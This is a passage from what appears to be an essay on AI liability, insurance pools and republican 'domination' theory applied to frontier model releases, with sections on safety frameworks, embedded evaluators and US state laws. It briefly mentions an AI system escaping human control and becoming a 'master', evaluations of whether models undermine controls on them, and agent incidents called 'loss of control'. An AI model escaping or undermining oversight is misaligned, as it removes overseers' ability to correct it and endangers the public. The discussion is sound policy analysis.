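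Under strict liability, she would still have to prove that the model caused her injury and that the criminals' part in it did not excuse the developer. Strict liability could also discourage useful releases. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, while customers and strangers receive much of the benefit, may hold back a model that does more good than harm. This is a serious objection to applying strict liability to every kind of loss, but it is weaker for catastrophic risks, for which the present law makes developers pay too little.

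Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's second proposal is to award them without proof of malice or recklessness when a limited incident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to pay for. The award would make up for the damages that nobody could collect after such a catastrophe.

Suppose the weakness that creates the one-in-a-million risk of a $20 trillion loss also has a 1 percent chance of causing a limited incident with $1 million of damage. The developer should face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, which is $20 million. Since it would pay only if the limited incident occurred, the award would have to be

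$20 million / 0.01 = $2 billion.

A large developer could pay $2 billion. Knowing this beforehand, it would spend up to about $20 million to remove the weakness, the same amount it would spend if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

The proposal deals with the incentive problem better than unlimited liability does. Its most obvious weakness is that courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe a thousand times higher than another, the award could range from $2 billion to $2 trillion, and the developer again could not pay the top of that range. Weil's method also depends on limited incidents that share a cause with the catastrophe but are much more likely. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier incident on which to base an award.

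American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and here the ratio would be 2,000 to one. The court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, so a large award might survive, particularly if a statute authorised it, but that is uncertain.

Punitive damages would also fail to compensate everyone exposed. In a breach like the one in Australia, Services Australia might have a claim because it had to pay for repairs. The patients were put at risk but not injured, so they normally could not sue in tort. The developer would pay for endangering them, but they would receive none of the money.

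### Compulsory insurance

Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that the people they injure can collect. A similar rule for AI developers would guarantee payment for limited losses, and insurers might demand better safeguards or charge careless companies more.

Insurance would do much less about a catastrophe. Suppose the law required each developer to carry $10 billion of cover. The insurer's expected loss from the one-in-a-million catastrophe would be

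$10 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $10,000.

No insurer would investigate a developer very thoroughly with just $10,000 at stake. The developer would have to pay for losses above the policy's limit, and victims would bear whatever the developer couldn't pay.

Weil would combine compulsory insurance with punitive damages, which gives the insurer more to lose. If a policy had to cover the $2 billion award, the insurer's expected cost would be 1 percent of that, or $20 million, which would give it good reason to inspect the model. But California and some other states do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so those rules would also have to change.

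A no-fault scheme would do more for victims of limited losses. Under the kind of motor scheme Handfield defends, people give up the right to sue a careless driver and in return are almost certain to receive something from insurance, though usually less than a court would award. Critics object that the careless driver escapes responsibility. Handfield cites Jules Coleman's reply that careless drivers could pay more into the insurance pool whether or not they hurt anyone. An AI scheme could likewise charge developers more for poor safeguards.

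The violinist might welcome such a scheme because she would not have to prove negligence or a defect. But if it paid only for injuries involving AI, she would still have to prove that a model had helped the attackers. She would not have to prove that under a general accident scheme like New Zealand's, which covers personal injuries from accidents whatever technology was responsible.

### A nuclear-style pool

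The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because they could not insure against a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and made sure some money would be available for victims. Congress has since extended it to 2065.

The money comes in two layers. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is

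$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

Nobody in the nuclear industry owes more than this for one accident. Above the limit, the Act commits Congress to do what it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly, but sets aside no money for this.

A similar pool could work for a moderately large AI disaster. Five frontier developers could match the nuclear fund by each promising to pay about $3.3 billion after an accident. Each would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety, which might make them more willing to share warnings. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, partly because they knew a disaster at one plant would hurt them all.

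Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could also encourage developers to accept safety certification. They acknowledge that the cap "does not limit the actual risk of harm". The cap would also worsen the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers, because a company able to pay $2 trillion would owe only a few billion. It might still be worthwhile if it applied only to developers that meet strict safety rules, but its value would depend on those rules.

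Split among ten million victims, $16.3 billion would give each person about $1,630, compared with a loss of $2 million each. The other arrangements would also leave victims with most of the loss.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who carries the rest of a $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American tort law | The developer and its insurers, if victims prove their case | Victims, unless a government helps |
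| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, or its importer or representative in the EU, with no legal cap | Victims, or a national fund where one exists |
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer, after a smaller incident | Victims, if the catastrophe happens anyway |
| Compulsory insurance of $10 billion | The insurer, then the developer | Victims, unless a government helps |
| Pool like Price-Anderson's | All contributing developers, up to about $16.3 billion | Victims, unless the legislature votes more money |

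A government that compensated the victims of a catastrophe would have to tax or borrow on a vast scale, so many victims would pay part of their own compensation. It would also have been insuring the developer for free since the model's release, when it could reasonably have charged a premium. Victims abroad could expect less, because Congress might compensate Americans harmed by an American model but would have little political reason to pay a patient in Nairobi, whose own government could not afford to.

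## When does deploying a model dominate the people exposed to it?

Suppose a government did find the money and fully compensated the patient in Nairobi for her losses from an AI-assisted attack. A month later, the developer releases its next model. Nobody asks her about it, she cannot stop it, and how much danger she faces depends on people in California she will never meet. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, call this dependence domination and think she can object to it even if it never harms her.

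### The kind master

Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts with a Roman slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave isn't free, because he can spend his days as he likes only as long as his master allows it. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

Pettit develops this view from two older ones. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only if something prevents him from doing what he wants. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself just by coming to enjoy prison. Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors, including doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will.

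A master's power is arbitrary if he can interfere for no reason beyond his own wishes, without facing a significant penalty or owing anyone a justification. Even if he makes only good decisions and is unlikely to harm the people subject to his power, it is arbitrary as long as they cannot control it. Pettit finds modern parallels in a husband whom the law favours over his wife and an employer who may fire workers for any reason.

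In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, misrepresent it, or replace it with a worse one. This account applies to risk because making an option more likely to lead to harm replaces it with a worse one. A patient who could once leave her records with a hospital fairly safely might, after a model's release, have to choose between leaving them there at greater risk and going without treatment.

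Pettit doesn't think people need protection against every such power. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and entering contracts, which people need to live well in their society. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The law need not provide all of this protection, because fear of disgrace sometimes restrains powerful people well enough.

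### From masters to risks

Maheshwari and Nyholm extend the account to risk in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, using two cases from American news reports. In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were throwing rocks at Google's self-driving test cars and slashing their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a couple named O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Companies had moved such tests to Arizona from states with stricter safety rules.

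In the other case, in March 2020, contractors had janitors clean offices used by people with Covid-19 without telling the janitors about the infections. The technology and finance staff in the same buildings received full information and protection. Ms Carrion, a janitor in a similar position at Citigroup, asked, "So who guarantees my safety?"

The car missed the boy, and Ms Carrion did not catch the virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the people who imposed these risks still wronged both families by deciding, at their own discretion, which safe options others would have. Someone who catches a virus through her own carelessness may have faced the same probability of infection, but she had some control over it.

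The first of their account's three features is a difference in power. Ms Carrion's employers could expose her to infection, while she could not do the same to them without risking her job. But the two sides can also be equal. Maheshwari and Nyholm count it as domination when two drunk drivers speed towards each other, each putting the other's life at risk.

The second feature is dependency, which is greater the more a person would lose by leaving. A swimmer depends on her coach not to push her too hard, but she can find another coach. A worker who could easily get another job depends on her boss only slightly. Ms Carrion could escape the risk only by giving up her pay.

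The third feature, arbitrariness, comes in degrees. It depends on how many of a person's options someone else can affect, how important those options are, and whether she has access to reliable safeguards. Exposure doesn't have to be frequent, since a terrorist can dominate a group's members by threatening them once.

People under arbitrary power also change their behaviour. A slave learns to read his master's moods, and someone afraid of attack on the street may pay for taxis or stay at home. If she is never attacked, those precautions may be the reason. Similarly, a hospital that spends its own money on defences against AI-assisted attacks has changed its behaviour because of the threat, even if no attack ever succeeds.

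Paying people who are exposed to a risk may not end their domination. If Google had given the O'Polkas $10,000, it could still have sent its cars down their street again the next morning. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore want remedies that change the relationship between those who impose risks and those who bear them, for example by giving the people who bear them a part in the decision.

But some payments do reduce domination. If victims can take a company to court and win, the company no longer acts with complete impunity. This differs from a gift that the company can stop at any time, and the award has to be large enough to matter. For a developer worth $2 trillion, a $20 million award is

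$20 million / $2 trillion = 0.001 percent

of its value, which is unlikely to change its plans.

Douglas and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that anyone affected by a system who has no say over it depends on those who do, and risks being dominated by them. A patient whose surgeon operates with an AI-designed tool depends on both the surgeon and the tool's developer. Douglas and colleagues hold that the decision-makers' ethical responsibilities keep such dependence from becoming domination. On Pettit's stricter account, a master still dominates even if he takes his responsibilities seriously. The developer's duty to explain itself protects the patient from domination only if someone can enforce it.

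### A frontier release, feature by feature

Outsiders have less power than the developer because they cannot impose a comparable risk on it. The gap is smaller for a government, which can threaten fines, or a large bank, which can hire a security team, than for a farmer, who can do neither.

Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that risk may not create the problem in the janitors' case, because employers may already dominate their workers in other ways. They reply that an employer who gains power over a worker's health, as well as her hours, dominates her more than before. The objection is weaker for a frontier release because most outsiders had no dealings with the developer beforehand, so any domination of them must come from its power over the risk.

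Dependency varies with the kind of harm. A hospital with good backups and spare systems depends less on the developer's decisions than one without them, though both also depend on whether criminals choose to attack. A hospital could escape this dependency completely only by going offline, which would make it hard to treat patients. Ms Carrion could at least have resigned, and the O'Polkas could have moved to another town, but people can't move away from a model that might cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

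Arbitrariness is harder to judge. Developers largely set the safety criteria by which they judge their own models, which suggests that they release models more or less at will. They don't have complete impunity, as the Tumbler Ridge families' lawsuits against OpenAI show. But people who escape unharmed normally cannot sue, so a developer has far more impunity when the risk it imposes harms no one than when someone gets hurt.

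On this account, a release dominates outsiders if it endangers something they need for an ordinary life, they cannot reasonably avoid the danger, and neither they nor anyone answerable to them can block the release or penalise the developer for it. Most frontier releases probably meet these conditions to some degree, though a minor update to a model that writes advertisements probably doesn't.

Whether a developer meets the conditions doesn't depend on how careful it is. Outsiders are lucky if a company tests its models thoroughly and holds back the dangerous ones, but it can still dominate them, as a kind master dominates his slaves. Strictly, the domination begins before any release, because it consists in the company's power to release what it likes.

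### The sober driver

The problem of paralysis arises here too. If sober drivers and people who throw a frisbee in a park dominate everyone they might hit, the account seems to imply that much of ordinary life is wrong.

Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such domination counts against an act but that the act's benefits often outweigh it. They think the benefits do not outweigh the domination of the janitors, who kept their wages, or of Mr O'Polka, who might one day ride in a safer car. But they don't clearly explain why benefits count for drivers and not for Google. Elsewhere they write that domination probably makes a risk impermissible whatever its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with this reply.

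Pettit's account offers a better answer. Drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and face punishment if they drive dangerously. The people they endanger have some influence over these rules through elections, and many of them drive too. A sober driver's power over a pedestrian is therefore far from arbitrary. A frisbee player's power is less controlled but fairly trivial, and Pettit doesn't require protection against trivial interference.

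The objection does limit the account, because it shows that domination cannot make every risky act wrong. If a developer had good evidence that its new model could help stop an epidemic within weeks, it could be right to release the model without waiting for anyone's approval. Outsiders would still have reason to want a say in the next release.

### Children, animals and people not yet born

Domination doesn't seem to explain why it is wrong to impose some risks on children and animals, because Pettit's ideal concerns relations between adults. In his account of a free society, its adult, able-minded and relatively permanent residents should have the status of free persons. But it is wrong for a parent to smoke in a small flat and expose the children to a risk of lung cancer. It was also wrong for the Chinese researcher He Jiankui to expose healthy babies to unknown dangers by editing the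 genes of twin girls, whose birth he announced in 2018. And it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping dog.

Maheshwari and Nyholm offer two replies. The first is that domination may be only one way of violating a deeper principle, such as a duty not to disregard others' serious interests. The second is that imposing risks may be wrong for several independent reasons, so that the smoking parent's wrong is a failure in a duty of care rather than domination.

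Either reply saves the account but makes it less plausible. If an attack on a hospital endangers a mother and her baby in the same ward, it would be strange for the developer to have wronged them for completely unrelated reasons. It seems more natural to say that the developer disregarded the safety of both, and that the mother can also complain that she had no say.

Pettit's mention of residents leaves unclear whether his account covers foreigners, who make up most of the outsiders to any frontier model. He defines free status within a particular society and mostly leaves international questions aside, though he argues elsewhere that peoples should be free from domination by multinational bodies. That idea could cover a company whose products endanger people abroad. But it applies to peoples, so we would still need to work out what an individual patient in Nairobi could demand.

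Future people are harder to count as dominated, because whoever dominates them has to be around to interfere in their lives. They are in one way the most powerless outsiders of all, since a company today can affect them and they can do nothing to the company. But a woman born in 2080 might live with damage from a model released in 2026 after the people who released it have died. They would have harmed her, but they would not dominate her, because they would have no further power over her.

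If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so nobody could dominate them. People alive now could object that the developer had power over their own lives and their hopes for their descendants. This is a serious complaint, but it leaves out most of what many people think would be bad about extinction. Cases like this show that domination is not a complete theory of wrongful risk, but they don't weaken the complaint of an adult alive today.

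### Accidents and unintended actions

A slave is subject to his master's will, but nobody wills an accident. If a model does something its developer never intended, the people it harms might seem more like victims of a storm than like slaves. OpenAI made roughly this point about the Medicare breach.

Still, somebody decided to run the agent. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden may not control it very well, but he alone decides whether his neighbours live next to a tiger, and telling them he can't predict what it will do wouldn't reassure them. Douglas and colleagues accept that developers have less control over AI than over ordinary software, because models learn their rules from data, but point out that developers still control what they do to reduce the risks.

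A person can also dominate others without meaning to harm them. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination includes negligent and reckless conduct, and they describe Google's tests in Chandler as a negligent failure of care. Pettit's account likewise includes the power to treat people's interests with "negligent indifference".

Pettit also requires that an agent know about its power in order to dominate anyone. This condition creates a problem for AI. A developer that skipped its safety tests might not know that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be perverse if this ignorance made outsiders freer. The best answer is probably that the developer does know it can expose the public to an untested model, which is already a considerable power. The harm looks more like bad luck than domination if nobody could have suspected the danger, as when chemists introduced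 CFC refrigerants around 1930 without knowing that these would damage the ozone layer.

An AI system might become the master, even if it has no moral agency. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. An AI system that had escaped human control might qualify, and people under its control would then be unfree even if it treated them very well, just as a kind master's slave is unfree. This explains better than any calculation of injuries could why someone might dread a permanent loss of human control, even if it left everybody healthy and rich.

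### Does only probability matter?

Critics of the republican view, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how probable interference is. A mugger could attack almost anyone, so nobody would be free if the mere possibility of interference were enough to make a person unfree. If the critics are right, domination adds nothing to an ordinary risk assessment. An outsider would need to know how likely a release is to harm her, and who made the decision would matter only if it changed that probability.

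Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, replies that probability matters in some cases and not in others. Suppose a slave flatters his master so skilfully that his chance of a beating falls from 20 percent a year to 2 percent. The flattery makes him safer, but if freedom depended on probability, it would also make him much freer, which seems wrong.

Laborde argues that the master dominates because he has a "robustly empowered" will. The law supports him, other masters will help him or look away, and everyone knows this. He keeps this power whatever his mood. A mugger in a country with effective courts has no such support and must expect punishment, so he doesn't dominate people even when he succeeds in robbing them.

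Laborde calls the intermediate case contingent domination. A racist police officer, for example, may or may not have colleagues who will cover up for him. Since it is uncertain whether he has the power, the people he threatens are unfree in proportion to the probability that he does.

Laborde leaves companies aside, but the distinctions are useful for AI. A thief who uses a model to rob a bank resembles the mugger. The spies who used Claude Code, if Anthropic is right that a state sponsored them, are more like officers who can count on their superiors. A developer's power to impose the risk is fairly robust, because the law often lets it release a model without asking outsiders, and investors and customers help it do so. But it has no such support for injuring people, because a court may then make it pay damages.

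Probability still matters in deciding whether a power is serious. A hospital patient has little reason to fear a developer that can impose only an expected loss of ten cents on her. But the developer also decides how risky its future models will be, and she can't reliably estimate the risk from decisions it hasn't made yet.

Laborde also argues that under contingent domination, people's own assessment of the risk deserves weight if it rests on sound evidence. Young black men, for example, may know things about the local police that no official statistic records. Outsiders to frontier AI, by contrast, usually know far less about a model than its developer does. Their fears are therefore weaker evidence of the risk, but their lack of knowledge also gives them a reason to demand better information.

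Suppose two developers release identical models with identical risks, now and in every future year. One needs permission from a body that outsiders can petition and whose members they can vote out, while the other answers to nobody. If only probability matters, outsiders have no reason to prefer the first developer. I expect most people would prefer it anyway, but much of that preference may come from doubting that the risks would stay the same. Anyone who is sure that this doubt explains the whole preference should also accept that the kind master's slave is free if the master is reliable enough. The objection defeats the account for someone who accepts this, but for everyone else it shows only that a power over very small risks matters little.

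### Kolodny's challenge

In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. He thinks people mainly object to subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit replied in a draft for a seminar at New York University in September 2026.

Kolodny thinks the republican view makes domination inescapable. If everyone else in the world joined together to harm you, they would succeed. If being able to harm you is enough to dominate you, this imaginary group already dominates you, and so do countless others. A state strong enough to protect you from them would dominate you as well.

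Pettit argues that an agent dominates you only if it already exists and can interfere with you. The possibility that such an agent will come to exist is not enough. Even a room full of hostile racists dominates a newcomer only if each of them knows that the others would back him up. By the same reasoning, a developer with a finished model and the means to release it has power over outsiders now, but a company that someone might found in 2030 does not, although people may sensibly worry about it.

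This seems a good reply, and it means the account doesn't imply that every imaginable AI project is a master. Kolodny's own ideal also offers outsiders rather little. He thinks a person can be inferior only to another person, so a company could not subordinate anyone, though its executives might. To do so, they would need a real relationship with the people below them, and at least one side would have to act on or respond to the difference in power. A farmer who has never heard of OpenAI isn't subordinate to its chief executive in this sense. Pettit adds that, on Kolodny's view, the powerful can sometimes end subordination by changing their attitude. His example is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose goodwill could solve his wife Nora's problem even while the law left him in charge of her.

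Another of Kolodny's arguments is more threatening. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks interference always comes down to invading someone's body or property, or to leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. If so, we can say that a dangerous release is wrong because the developer took away a level of safety the outsider was entitled to, without mentioning domination.

But somebody has to decide what level of safety she is entitled to. As long as developers largely set their own safety criteria, her entitlement depends on the party it is supposed to protect her from, so she has a complaint about power as well as safety. If independent institutions set and enforced the standard, domination might explain little of any complaint she still had, but republicans could reasonably regard that as a success.

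### When competition forces the release

A developer may say that it would gladly wait, but its rivals would release a similar model anyway. If that is true, it is hard to see how any single company could dominate the people exposed.

Imagine five developers, each able to release a dangerous model this year. All five are responsible companies, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

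1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent.

When any one of several companies can expose outsiders to a risk without their consent, the outsiders are dominated even if every company means well. The goodwill of the others doesn't protect them if one company changes its mind. Competition makes that more likely, because each company becomes less likely to hold back once it expects the others to go ahead.

Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so he disagrees with republicans who would say that the market itself dominates people here. For him, poverty, prejudice and economic arrangements matter because they make it easy for some agents to dominate others. The five developers don't form a single agent. Pettit requires the members of a group to act knowingly on a common plan, and these companies are competing with one another.

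Power is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, when the people subject to it don't control it. A company that would go bankrupt if it delayed a release may not be acting at will, but its power over outsiders is still arbitrary, because pressure from rivals gives them no control over the company. Likewise, a slave who has to work harder because his master is in debt is no freer than a slave whose master has no debts.

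So competition doesn't rule out domination, though it may reduce the blame that any one company deserves. Pettit accepts that people can have a justified complaint even when there is no one to accuse, and that they should then take it to whoever can put things right, usually the state. If one of the five developers in the example let outsiders block its releases, it would no longer dominate them, but the other four could still release whatever they liked. The outsiders would need to take their complaint to someone who can make rules for all five.

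## What would give exposed people control over the risk?

A rule that bound all five developers would take away the excuse that a rival would have released the model anyway. But if the five companies wrote the rule together and could change it whenever they liked, the people exposed, such as a patient in Nairobi, would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

### Four checks

Pettit's definition of arbitrary power suggests four checks on any arrangement for governing frontier AI:

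- Can the developer change the rule alone? If it can, it still acts at will.
- Does breaking the rule cost the developer anything? If not, it acts with impunity.
- Can outsiders contest a release? They need an effective way to challenge the decision and have it changed or reversed, so a chance to comment is not enough.
- Are people abroad represented? Control by Americans does nothing to free the people whom an American model exposes elsewhere.

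These checks measure control rather than safety, so even a scrupulous company could fail all four.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Safety frameworks are policies in which AI companies describe the catastrophic dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish them, and twelve had done so when SaferAI, a nonprofit, assessed the frameworks in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent for a practice it didn't mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, and commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

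Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54 percent, so companies could already have written much better frameworks.

SaferAI scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did, and it chose the criteria and weights itself. It had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whose models are safest. They are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to, since outsiders can't insist on a good practice that the company never promised.

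Almost all of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for mentioning research and information from industry forums. None of the twelve described a process for choosing the limit. Under OpenAI's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks."

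Companies can also remove a threshold from their frameworks after a model exceeds it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published a month later, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had a good reason, but it didn't publish one.

A safety promise gives exposed people very little control if the company that made it can withdraw it. Anthropic's framework once included a promise to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasons at length, and SaferAI's researchers offer this as a model of how to revise a framework openly. The change is defensible, because outsiders may be no safer if one careful company stops while careless ones carry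 on. But Anthropic made the change on its own authority, and the people the pledge protected could not vote on it or appeal against it.

### How much risk is too much?

Every framework depends on some idea of how much danger is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. That amount is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so the threshold works best as a filter for models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be.

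Older industries have risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

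Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting such risk thresholds for AI. A company that has fixed its threshold in advance will find it harder to persuade itself that a danger is tolerable as a launch date approaches. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can test.

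Companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. At the Seoul summit, governments said they intended to identify intolerable levels of risk. Yet the SaferAI assessment found that no company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI came fairly close for misuse, naming more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave no probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to define criteria for acceptable risk, but the companies still write the criteria. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed setting risk criteria among the field's open problems.

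Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set limits on the risk. Setting a limit means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and how to treat uncertainty. Engineers have no special authority on these questions, and a company that profits from releasing the model has a conflict of interest.

A regulator can also limit the total. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Suppose the whole industry made 50 such releases a year for ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such success would be

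1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9 percent.

Every company could have kept to its limit each time. Only somebody with authority over all of them could have decided that 4.9 percent was too much.

The objections to regulators setting the risk limit are mostly practical. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and a limit fixed in law might be out of date within a year. Lobbying could also produce a lax limit, which companies could then cite as official permission. These are good reasons to let experts estimate the risk and to review the limit often, but they seem weaker as reasons to let developers choose the limit, since developers' estimates are unreliable too and developers have more to gain from a lax limit.

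### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A regulator or a citizen who wants to challenge a release first needs to know what the developer knows. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly. This is a considerable improvement, since all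 twelve frameworks in the SaferAI assessment had scored 0 percent on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, but it also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it.

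OpenAI named four organisations as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their task requires it.

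That is deep access, but it falls short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to appoint them. But he also argues that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems fair.

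Both companies pick the people who check them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI evaluators have reputations to protect and may be more honest than the Gujarati auditors were, but a similar central fund would remove much of the temptation to favor the companies they evaluate.

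Even a perfectly independent evaluator would only supply information. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous and said so, Anthropic could still release it.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an external auditor, and puts an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

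According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a later meeting, on 3 December, to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

The companies will also meet regularly to establish the standards, so auditors may be checking the companies against rules the companies wrote together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with a proposed federal framework, whose audits and risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. Someone has to decide how safe a model must be before an auditor can certify that it meets that standard.

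Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one could still face that charge. But the accord gives outsiders no way to stop a release, and it gives people abroad no role.

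Voluntary restraint also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel, but this usually isn't a problem when a statute requires them to do so.

In June, Trump ordered a separate scheme for the American government to examine frontier models before release. It is also voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that officials were not publishing the scheme's rules. There may be security reasons to keep particular tests secret, but people can't object that a release breaks a rule they aren't allowed to read.

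### What the American states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company worth $500 billion, that is

$1 million / $500 billion = 0.0002 percent

of its value. The law also rewards vagueness, since a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. A developer may still rewrite its framework, though it must publish its reasons for any material change.

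New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Developers must publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a final version that relies on disclosure instead. Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring, also requires safety audits. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own framework, but may have no grounds to object that the framework's limits are too lax if the company chose them.

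In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state. But both California and New York leave enforcement to their attorneys general, so a patient who thinks a release breaks these laws can't use them to sue the developer and has to rely on an official to act. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Californians have some say in the decision to sue because they elect their attorney general, but Australians affected by the Medicare breach have none.

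### What Europe can do

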